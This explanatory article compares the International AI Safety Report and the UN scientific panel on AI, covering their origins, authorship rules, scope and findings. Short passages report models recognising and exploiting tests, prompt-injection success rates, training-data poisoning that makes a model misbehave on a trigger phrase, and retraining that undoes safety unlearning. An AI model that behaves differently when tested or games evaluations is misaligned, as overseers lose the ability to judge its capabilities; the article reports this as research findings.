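# International scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel, and what they can settle between rival states

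## What a scientific assessment body does and how AI came to have two

Two international panels of experts review research on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it, and its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they published a preliminary report in July. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

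Both bodies produce scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research by a group of experts. The experts gather the published studies on a question, judge how strong each one's evidence is, and write down what researchers agree on, what they dispute and what nobody has studied properly. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts. The experts do no new research themselves, and governments put that limit in writing for both bodies. In the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), the summit's chair promised a summary of "the best of existing research" with no new material. UN member states asked for much the same thing from the UN Panel in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

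People cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC, as the model for this work. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. Its member governments, of which there were 195 at the start of 2024, commission the reports and approve the summaries, but scientists do the writing. Hundreds of researchers volunteer as authors, thousands more comment on the drafts, and the authors use a fixed vocabulary to state how sure they are of each finding, according to a fact sheet from the IPCC (2024). The IPCC has completed six full assessments, and negotiators at the UN climate conferences rely on them. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the Bletchley delegates that the IPCC had inspired his proposal for an AI report, according to the UK government's *Prime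 Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In January 2026 the White House announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, as Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* recounts.

### How assessment differs from research, regulation and inspection

The UN Panel's treatment of jobs shows what an assessment adds to the studies it reviews. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared findings from two countries. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. In Danish data, the effect on employment, hours and wages was close to zero. The Panel collected neither set of data, but from the comparison it concluded that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. No single-country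 study could have supported that conclusion. Differences in method or timing might also explain the gap, but sceptical readers can look up both studies and dispute the conclusion, which they could not do if the Panel had relied on a private experiment.

A regulator issues rules and can penalise those who break them. The European Union, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents. Neither AI body can impose requirements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. UN Panel members present a yearly report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate discussion forum for governments and other interested parties, which has no power to make rules either.

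Inspectors have a right of access to a particular place or thing, such as a laboratory or a computer system, to check whether its owner is keeping to an agreement. Arms-control specialists call this verification. Resolution 79/325 does not entitle UN Panel members to enter a company's data centre or test a model. They may consult outside experts informally, but otherwise they rely on what others have made public, which is limited for the most capable systems. The UN Panel reports that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see whatever test data the developers choose to share.

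Governments were already treating scientific review and model testing differently at the Bletchley Park summit. On 2 November 2023 the summit's chair issued one statement on the scientific report and another on testing. The first lists 29 countries and the European Union as supporters, including China and the United States. The second, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, including the United States but not China, along with the European Union and the leading Western AI companies. The likely reason for the difference is that a review of published work exposes nobody's secrets, whereas testing an unreleased model might.

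### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

The UN borrowed this phrase from the IPCC, and the Safety Report follows the same rule in other words. The IPCC explains that its reports may project how the climate will change under different scenarios and discuss what follows from each possible response, but may not tell policymakers which response to choose.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are an example from AI. The UN Panel reports that a country using such a model can keep sensitive data at home, and that no foreign producer can cut off its access. It also reports that users can remove the safeguards, and that the producer cannot see or stop misuse. These findings are relevant to whether a government should allow or encourage open-weight models, but the government makes that decision, and it may care more about independence than about misuse, or the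 reverse.

This rule is hard to keep. In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a history of the IPCC's attempts to follow it, Martin Mahony argues that scientists and governments have to renegotiate what the rule allows each time the science or the politics changes. His main case is the "burning embers" diagram, which IPCC authors devised for the 2001 assessment to show, in deliberately blurred colours, at what levels of warming different kinds of damage would set in. They wanted to help governments judge what counted as "dangerous" interference with the climate, the standard in the UN climate treaty, without making the judgement for them. A reviewer for the US government objected that merely implying there was enough evidence for such a judgement came too close to prescription. Other reviewers complained that the diagram placed the danger too far off. At the next assessment, a US reviewer found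 the chapter almost "theological", while a German reviewer wanted it to engage more closely with a target of 2°C. Some years later, the British delegation asked for the diagram's dotted lines to be removed so that it would look neutral.

These reviewers had much the same evidence but disagreed about where science stopped, and nobody had the standing to rule on it. Mahony draws on research showing that countries habitually draw that boundary in different places, so an international panel has no accepted definition to adopt.

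The UN Panel has already run into this difficulty. After observing that current AI systems reflect only a narrow range of the world's languages and cultures, it adds, "Proactive investment is needed." Many governments would agree, but this is advice on how to spend money, and a government that disliked it could fairly point that out.

Separating scientific assessment from policy debate does help, as the IPCC learned by experience. In its first round, from 1988 to 1990, one of its working groups served as a place to debate policy alternatives. According to Mahony, several developing countries disliked this mixture and did not want a body dominated by participants from richer states to become the main setting for climate policy. In 1990 a separate committee took over the negotiation of a treaty, and the IPCC came to see itself more firmly as a scientific body. For AI, the General Assembly separated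 the two functions from the start by creating the UN Panel for assessment and the Global Dialogue for discussion.

### What the two bodies assess

Both mainly study general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to, a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT, for example, can draft letters, write software and answer questions about medicine. A program that only plays chess is narrow AI. The boundary between the two is loose. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt similar models to many other tasks in biology.

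Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and few organisations can build them. The UN Panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It also reports that 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. Whether an assessment has consequences therefore depends more on the US and Chinese governments than on any others, and each regards the other as its chief competitor in AI.

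Both bodies observe that AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Policymakers in every country therefore face what both call the evidence dilemma. They need evidence to act well, but they may get it too late for action to work. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN Panel emphasizes the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. A government reluctant to regulate will find more support in Bengio and colleagues' account than in the UN Panel's.

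AI companies ran into the dilemma in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers tested new models and could neither show nor rule out that they would help a novice make a biological weapon. The developers released the models with extra safeguards, accepting that burden without proof of the danger. An assessment cannot supply the missing evidence, since it covers only existing research, but it can show governments how much is missing and whether experts elsewhere interpret the gap in the same way.

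### From Bletchley Park to the UN Panel

The Safety Report came first. A week before the summit, Sunak proposed an expert panel. The countries present agreed, and the British government commissioned Bengio and supplied the secretariat. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared six months later with contributions from 75 experts. Thirty countries, the European Union and the UN had nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on drafts. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025.

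About 30 governments therefore had a voice in the Safety Report, while the UN has 193 members. The UN Panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Much of the support for a second body came from such countries. When the General Assembly created the UN Panel, Iraq's delegate spoke for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

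The UN moved more slowly. In September 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy in which they decided to establish a panel and a dialogue on AI. They took another eleven months to settle the terms, which they adopted without a vote, according to the General Assembly's record of the resolution. The terms exclude military AI.

| Date | Safety Report | UN Panel |
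|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Countries at the Bletchley Park summit agree to support a report on the science of frontier AI | |
| May 2024 | Bengio publishes the interim report | |
| September 2024 | | General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact and decides to create a panel |
| January 2025 | First full edition appears | |
| August 2025 | | General Assembly adopts resolution 79/325, which sets the terms of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue |
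| February 2026 | Second full edition appears | General Assembly appoints the 40 members |
| July 2026 | | Members publish a preliminary report; the first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |

By the time the UN Panel had its members, Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the scope of the International AI Safety Report, partly to complement the UN's broader work. The 2026 edition dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier. The United Nations (2026) expects the UN Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, that report will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York that May.

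China and the United States both had places on the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2024 interim report. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences filled China's place, and a Department of Commerce official filled the American one. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. The UN Panel has two Chinese and two American members, who serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement to a finding does not commit their governments. Neither body can inspect American or Chinese laboratories or oblige either state to do anything. It is unclear what such a body can establish that both governments will accept and act on.

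## How the International AI Safety Report is made and what it says

Whether rival governments can rely on the Safety Report depends partly on who controls its wording. The UK government set the rules for this in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. Scientists write the text, the Chair has final say over it, and governments comment through people they nominate. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration here too, but it left out the IPCC's government approval step, so no state signs off any part of the Safety Report.

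### Who writes it and who has the last word

Britain commissioned the report, but under the rules Bengio, as Chair, decides what it covers, who joins the writing group and how the final version is worded. He also picks a group of senior advisers.

A Secretariat helps recruit the writers, convene the Expert Advisory Panel, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow. Most of its staff work in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and the rest work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The British state also owns the report's copyright. A government that distrusted Britain could object to this, but under the rules the Secretariat has no vote on content. In his foreword to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio wrote that Britain had agreed to "complete independence" for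 the scientists.

More than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, drafted the second edition and sent early drafts to outside specialists in each subject (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They then combined the drafts and sent the whole text to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft, although the writers were assessing those companies' models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, had reviewed the first edition, but no Chinese company appears among the reviewers of the second. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so reviewers could not remove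 passages they objected to.

The rules let the writers cite work that has not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait. The writers must choose high-quality sources and acknowledge their limits. In practice, some of the evidence comes from AI companies, since nobody else has it.

When panel members disagree about a passage, the Chair and the Secretariat first look for a version that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final text, and any who still object cannot block it but can have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix.

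### What a nomination commits a government to

The panel's members are nominated by governments, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and collects statistics. The panel provides "technical feedback only" and, according to Bengio and colleagues, endorses no policy or regulatory approach. Their text also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

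A nominating government has therefore agreed to very little. Its nominee reads drafts and attends at least two meetings for each report. The British government's July 2025 list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* adds a duty to "share and promote the findings" at home. By nominating someone, a government does not accept any finding or promise to change a law, hand over data or let anyone into a laboratory. The Australian government's web page about the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, names the Australian nominee, Liming Zhu, and repeats that the report makes no policy recommendations.

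The nominees also come from both government and industry, which makes it harder to read their comments as official positions. On the July 2025 list, Canada's nominee was its chief science adviser and Kenya's worked in the ministry responsible for digital affairs. Japan chose a Sony executive, and Mexico chose the managing director of a company called LobsterTel. The list also included an American government lawyer, but the 2026 edition, published seven months later, had no American nominee. Britain reconsiders the membership after each summit, so a government can leave the panel about as easily as it can join.

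The countries that backed the report did so by sending someone to comment on it. This did not mean that their governments, including China's and India's, endorsed any particular finding. The report's publicity suggests more support than that. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, refers to the report's "backing of 30 countries".

### Two editions and the updates between them

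| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who contributed | 96 | More than 100 |
| Countries with a nominee | 30 | 29 |
| Organisations with a nominee | UN, EU, OECD | UN, EU, OECD |
| Sections on particular risks | 13 | 8 |
| Page on which the conclusion starts | 214 | 146 |
| Evidence up to | 5 December 2024 | End of November 2025 |
| Summit that followed | Paris, February 2025 | India, February 2026 |

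The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has 220 pages and 1,451 references. Without the references, it is about a third shorter than the first. It drops the separate sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. It adds a section on human autonomy and another on how societies can absorb harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The gap between countries matters most to states without a large AI industry, which now have to look mainly to the UN Panel for an assessment of it. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety is closely tied to inclusion for his country and the global South.

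The writers learned in the first round how quickly a yearly report goes out of date. They finished writing on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front admitting that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought success on one of those tests was out of reach. He asked readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments.

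After that, the team began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. Bengio introduced the first, in October 2025, by writing that the field moved too quickly "for a single yearly publication to keep pace". That update covers AI capabilities and what they imply for risk. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-written questions in over 100 subjects, models released in early 2024 answered fewer than 5% correctly. By August 2025, the best answered about 26%. In a year, the longest software tasks that AI could finish half the time grew from ones that take a skilled person 18 minutes to ones that take over two hours.

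The report also gives reasons to doubt these gains. One study found that scores could fall by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Another found that models had reproduced parts of a well-known coding test word for word, which suggested that they had memorised those parts during training. Success rates on realistic office work stayed low.

The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), followed in November and covered safeguards. Both updates had the same chair, advisory panel and disclaimer about governments' views.

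### What the 2026 edition found

**Capabilities.** By the end of 2025, AI systems could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. They could also solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Yet they failed at counting the objects in a picture, and in long jobs they often could not recover from their own small mistakes. Bengio and colleagues call these uneven capabilities "jagged". At least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten did.

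The International AI Safety Report's most important caution about capabilities is what it calls the evaluation gap. Developers test models before release on questions with clear answers, while users give them messy tasks with missing information, so good test results tend to overstate how useful a model will be. A government that reads only the headline scores will expect too much of current systems. Tests before release do not reliably predict harm either.

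**Risks.** The 2026 edition divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The evidence varies widely and is strongest for harms that have already happened. There are many documented cases of people using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but nobody collects systematic data on how common they are. AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use their tools in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair software, and the report draws no conclusion about which side will gain more.

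Evidence about AI's influence on people comes mostly from experiments, which show that AI-written text can change beliefs as effectively as human-written text. Real-world manipulation with AI had been documented but was not yet widespread. Research on human autonomy is at an early stage, but some of it suggests that people who rely on AI tools think less critically and trust the output too readily. Tens of millions of people use "companion" apps that imitate a friend or partner, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

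The evidence is thinnest for two of the most serious risks. On biological weapons, the International AI Safety Report says that developers had failed to rule out the danger, but that it was hard to tell how far the need for materials and equipment still holds an attacker back. On loss of control, where AI systems would operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, the report says that systems at the end of 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities. It also says that models were recognising tests more often and finding ways to exploit them. This weakens the conclusion about loss of control, because judgements about what a model cannot do usually depend on tests, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed if the model behaves differently when tested.

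Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of all this evidence in ordinary words such as "early evidence" and "well-documented", whereas the IPCC uses a fixed scale. The words are easy to read but harder to compare, so a minister cannot tell from them whether the evidence on manipulation is stronger than the evidence on critical thinking.

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models become more capable. This was voluntary in most countries, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information that outsiders need to judge how well a plan works.

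The second Key Update describes technical safeguards in detail. Developers usually train a model by having people rate its answers, then adjusting it to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters are inconsistent and miss errors, so the method carries over some of their mistakes. Developers therefore also train models against simulated attacks, filter what users type and what the model returns, and watch for misuse after release. Engineers call this approach defence-in-depth, since one layer may catch what another misses.

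Every layer of safeguards has weaknesses. In a prompt injection, an attacker feeds a model text designed to get round its safeguards. According to developers' figures for models released up to July 2025, an attacker with ten tries succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. Attackers may need to plant only 250 documents in a model's training data to make it misbehave in response to a particular phrase. Researchers have tried to remove harmful knowledge from open-weight models, but others reversed this by retraining the models on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looked more durable, and it seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text.

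Bengio and colleagues conclude that nobody can say with confidence how well these measures work in practice, partly because developers change their models faster than researchers can test the safeguards. Governments can infer that a company's list of safeguards does not show that its model is safe. They still do not know how much protection the safeguards provide, which would be more useful in deciding whether to rely on voluntary measures.

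### How the writers word a disagreement

The British rules require the writers to say where experts agree and, where they disagree, to explain why and present the debate objectively. The writers usually state the question, then give each camp's view. On jobs, they write that some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs lost, while others argue that widespread automation could cut employment and wages considerably. They do not say how many economists hold each view or which view is more likely to be right.

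The International AI Safety Report sometimes explains how a disagreement among researchers affects policy, which is more useful to a policymaker than the opinions alone. One such disagreement is over how quickly businesses will take up new AI systems. Some researchers point to how fast programmers adopted coding assistants, and expect others to follow once they see gains in productivity. Others reply that organisations and regulators need years to adapt, however good the technology is. The report explains that rules written for rapid adoption will come too early if adoption is slow, and that rules written for slow adoption will be too weak if it is rapid.

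A third case is the word "reasoning," which developers apply to some recent models that generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers dispute whether this is reasoning or an elaborate kind of pattern-matching. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* uses the word, but a footnote explains that it refers only to an observable change in how the models work. The update reports the evidence against "genuine" reasoning, including models that reached correct answers through faulty logic, and leaves the question open.

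This kind of wording lets people with opposed views sign the same text, which matters if both Chinese and American scientists are to contribute. But readers cannot tell whether "some" means half the field or a handful of people. The report also gives no number when it claims a majority, as in "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve".

### Four scenarios for 2030

The largest disagreement is about how far AI will advance by 2030. For the 2026 edition, the writers worked with the OECD, which had developed four scenarios. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* draws on expert opinion and the organisation's trial indicators of AI capability.

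In the first scenario, progress stalls. AI systems in 2030 can quickly do a range of tasks that would take people hours, but they still make things up, and a person has to give them detailed instructions and check the results. This could happen if larger training runs stopped bringing worthwhile gains, if developers could not get enough chips, or if investors lost patience. The OECD compares this scenario with the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

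In the second scenario, progress slows. Systems are useful assistants that can operate a computer, remember what matters and correct some of their own errors, but they cannot reliably learn new skills. The comparison is with antibiotics. Researchers found many between the 1940s and 1960s, but fewer once the easy discoveries ran out.

In the third scenario, progress continues at its recent pace and AI systems become something like expert colleagues. They can do many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month, with a human setting the general direction. The OECD compares this continued progress to Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years over five decades.

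In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates, helped by AI systems that contribute more and more to developing their successors. By 2030, AI systems match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, pursue broad goals on their own, and revise those goals when circumstances change. Robots still mostly lag behind people at physical work, except at tasks they were built for. The precedent for this acceleration is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because of new methods.

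The third scenario is close to what the report's own trend data imply, at least for software. The report says that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would grow from half an hour at the end of 2025 to roughly 60 hours at the start of 2030 and 190 hours by the end of that year, a little over a month of full-time work. The report cautions that the trend comes from tidy, well-specified tasks and that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs. Still, anyone who thinks the third scenario is far-fetched has to explain why the trend would slow.

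Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but attach no probability to any of them. The same chapter reports probabilities for a related question. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled at predicting events of all kinds. When the question supposed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimates rose to 18%. None of these figures is the chance of the fourth scenario, which concerns how capable AI systems are in 2030, because a threefold speed-up for two years might or might not produce that level of capability.

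Leaving probabilities out is reasonable, because researchers cannot reliably predict when a given ability will appear or when more computing power will stop helping, and a figure such as 30% would suggest knowledge that nobody has. But a finance ministry needs some idea of how likely the fourth scenario is to decide how much to spend preparing for it, so it will make its own guess. A government can also pick the scenario that suits its existing policy and cite an international report in support. Bengio and colleagues write that the gaps in the evidence make contingency planning across several scenarios "essential", which is sensible and about as close to a policy recommendation as their rules allow.

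In all four scenarios, including the one where progress stalls, AI systems in 2030 can do work that takes people hours, so no government can plan on the technology becoming less capable than it was at the end of 2025.

The UK government has since published its own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*. It has five scenarios on three tracks, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, with no separate track for a complete stall. The scenarios also vary factors that the OECD's four scenarios mostly leave in the background, including how far countries cooperate on AI.

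### Whether there will be a third edition

No government appears to have announced a third edition as of early October 2026. The February 2024 rules covered only the interim version and the first full edition, and included a request that the Secretariat "explore options" for later ones. Britain then commissioned the second edition, whose Secretariat was again based in the AI Security Institute, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release from Bengio's office.

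Each version so far has been prepared for a summit. Bengio presented the interim report in Seoul in May 2024, and the two full editions came out just before the summits in Paris and India. A General Assembly resolution requires the UN Panel to report every year, but the Safety Report has no such requirement, and a third edition depends on some government, most likely Britain's, deciding to commission it.

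## How the UN scientific panel on AI works and what it has found

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly ordered an annual report, set rules for choosing the panel's members, and barred them from covering one subject.

### What the General Assembly asked for

The members' main task is an annual summary report on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, which they present at the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, and any government can question them there. Governments can comment on these occasions, but they have no right to amend or approve the text, and UN officials have no veto. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel, its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

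The members may also write thematic briefs, short papers on one subject, whenever they think one necessary. The resolution describes an annual report "including thematic briefs", which could mean that the briefs are chapters of that report, but the members take it as permission to publish them separately during the year. In September 2026 they issued one on loss of control over AI. If briefs could appear only in the annual report, governments would have had to wait until 2027 for it.

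The Global Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, alongside other UN meetings. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. In 2027 they must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact. A finding must therefore be presented, included in the summary and raised in the consultation before it can influence a negotiated text, and no government has to respond to it at any of these steps.

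### What the non-military limit removes

The first paragraph of the UN General Assembly resolution confines the work of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this limit over successive drafts. In one June 2025 draft, "non-military" described only the scope of the Global Digital Compact. In the next, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the text restricted the Panel's own activities, and member states adopted that wording in August. The earlier "focuses on" wording might have left Panel members free to discuss a military use of AI where it was relevant to a civilian one.

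The preliminary report therefore leaves out military uses of AI and lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision. The panel also places the malicious use of chemical and biological technology outside its mandate, but only in the military domain. That appears to exclude a state's weapons programme but not misuse by terrorist groups. The panel lists such misuse among the gaps in the evidence. It says that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use a biological agent, but that researchers do not understand well how large the danger is.

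Because the UN Panel does not cover military AI, a government that fears a rival's AI-guided weapons will learn nothing about them from it. The exclusion probably also made the Panel easier to accept, since no state had to worry that 40 outsiders would assess its armed forces. In some fields, the boundary between civilian and military AI is hard to find. The members write at length about AI models that discover flaws in software, an ability equally useful to military hackers, criminals and security teams, but they discuss only civilian uses and private misuse. The UN General Assembly dealt with military AI in a separate resolution, which excludes the civilian domain.

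### Who the members are and who pays for their work

The UN invited applications to the panel from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The UN's digital office, its education and science agency UNESCO, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Their terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

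The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. No country may have more than two members, and only the United States, China and Germany have two. The United States and China, which develop almost all the leading models, therefore hold four of the 40 seats, while eight members come from African countries. The panel includes members from rival states, such as Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan.

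Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout the term. These promises have limits, because a scientist at a state institute still depends on the state for a salary. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Maria Ressa acknowledged at the meeting on 19 June 2026 that the pull of governments and industry "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table". Later in the meeting, the European Union's delegate asked how the Panel handles members' ties to technology companies, AI laboratories and national research institutes.

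Under the resolution, one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, which makes it easy for the two bodies to avoid duplicating work but makes them less useful as checks on each other. The UN Panel cites Bengio and colleagues for the evidence dilemma and for its finding that developers control safety data, so the appearance of either point in both reports does not amount to two independent confirmations.

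The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, with help from the ITU and UNESCO. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report, and they answered to the Panel on its content. The General Assembly provided no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to manage "within existing resources" and invited donations, which the UN must make public. The listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the United States or China. The secretariat writes that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors. The Panel settled the report's structure at a three-day meeting in Madrid, and in June Bengio asked delegates to pay for more meetings in person.

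### What the members mean by consensus

A notice at the front of the preliminary report describes the content as "a broad consensus" among the panel's members and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It also calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where the members presumably meant "not unanimous". The General Assembly had set no rule for reaching agreement, so the members had to choose their own.

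The panel's members split into seven working groups, one for each subject, and each member ranked the groups and chose one. Members could also read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the seven, handled urgent decisions. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. The members describe no outside review of the draft like the one the Safety Report goes through, but Bengio said the panel might set up a way to consult other experts in future.

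Ressa described the report to the General Assembly as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. If so, governments should read the report as cautious. But at the launch on 1 July she went further and called its contents "the minimum we all agree on", according to UN Transcripts. The printed notice does not support this, because it allows a member to sign the report while rejecting some of its findings.

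The Safety Report's rules let an objector publish a dissenting view in the report, but the UN Panel's notice mentions no such option. An official in Washington or Beijing therefore cannot find out whether the American or Chinese members accepted a particular sentence. This may protect members from pressure at home, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence of what experts in rival countries both believe.

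### Scope and authority compared with the Safety Report

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Commission from the British government | General Assembly resolution |
| Who chooses the experts | The Chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who settles the wording | The Chair | The members, by broad consensus |
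| Subject | General-purpose AI, mainly risks at the frontier | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Biological weapons | Assesses the risk | Covers misuse by non-state groups, as an evidence gap |
| Duty to report | None | Every year |
| Latest report | 220 pages, 1,451 references | 58 pages, 386 references |

The UN Panel has the broader political mandate because every member state had a say in creating it. The Safety Report goes deeper on the most dangerous capabilities, so it is more useful to a ministry that wants to know whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon. Ministries planning for schools, farming or local languages will get more from the UN Panel.

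### Findings across the seven domains

**AI science.** The UN Panel finds that progress has not slowed and may be speeding up. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The members warn that many tests have become too easy to distinguish between strong models. They also explain that a model learns to vary the sentences it has seen, for instance by changing a name or a place, and that many such changes leave a sentence fluent but make it false.

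**Applications.** The evidence of benefit is strongest for AI built for a single task. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and clinics were ready to treat those who needed it. General chatbots had mixed results in an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students whose chatbot gave guided hints did 127% better. Those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment.

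**The economy.** Forecasts of AI's contribution to the economy vary too widely to plan around. Cautious researchers expect AI to raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years, while others expect economic output to be 5% to 7% higher. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Most of the studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so the panel's members doubt that the results apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

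**Human rights and information.** Extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions can add another 27%. False claims were as persuasive as true ones. A study covering 37 countries found that language models rate countries with tighter control of the media more favourably. The members suggest that state media may be influencing models through their training data, which would give governments a reason to do so deliberately.

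**Culture and children.** Current models offer little or nothing in most of the world's 7,000 or more languages. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures manipulated into sexual images.

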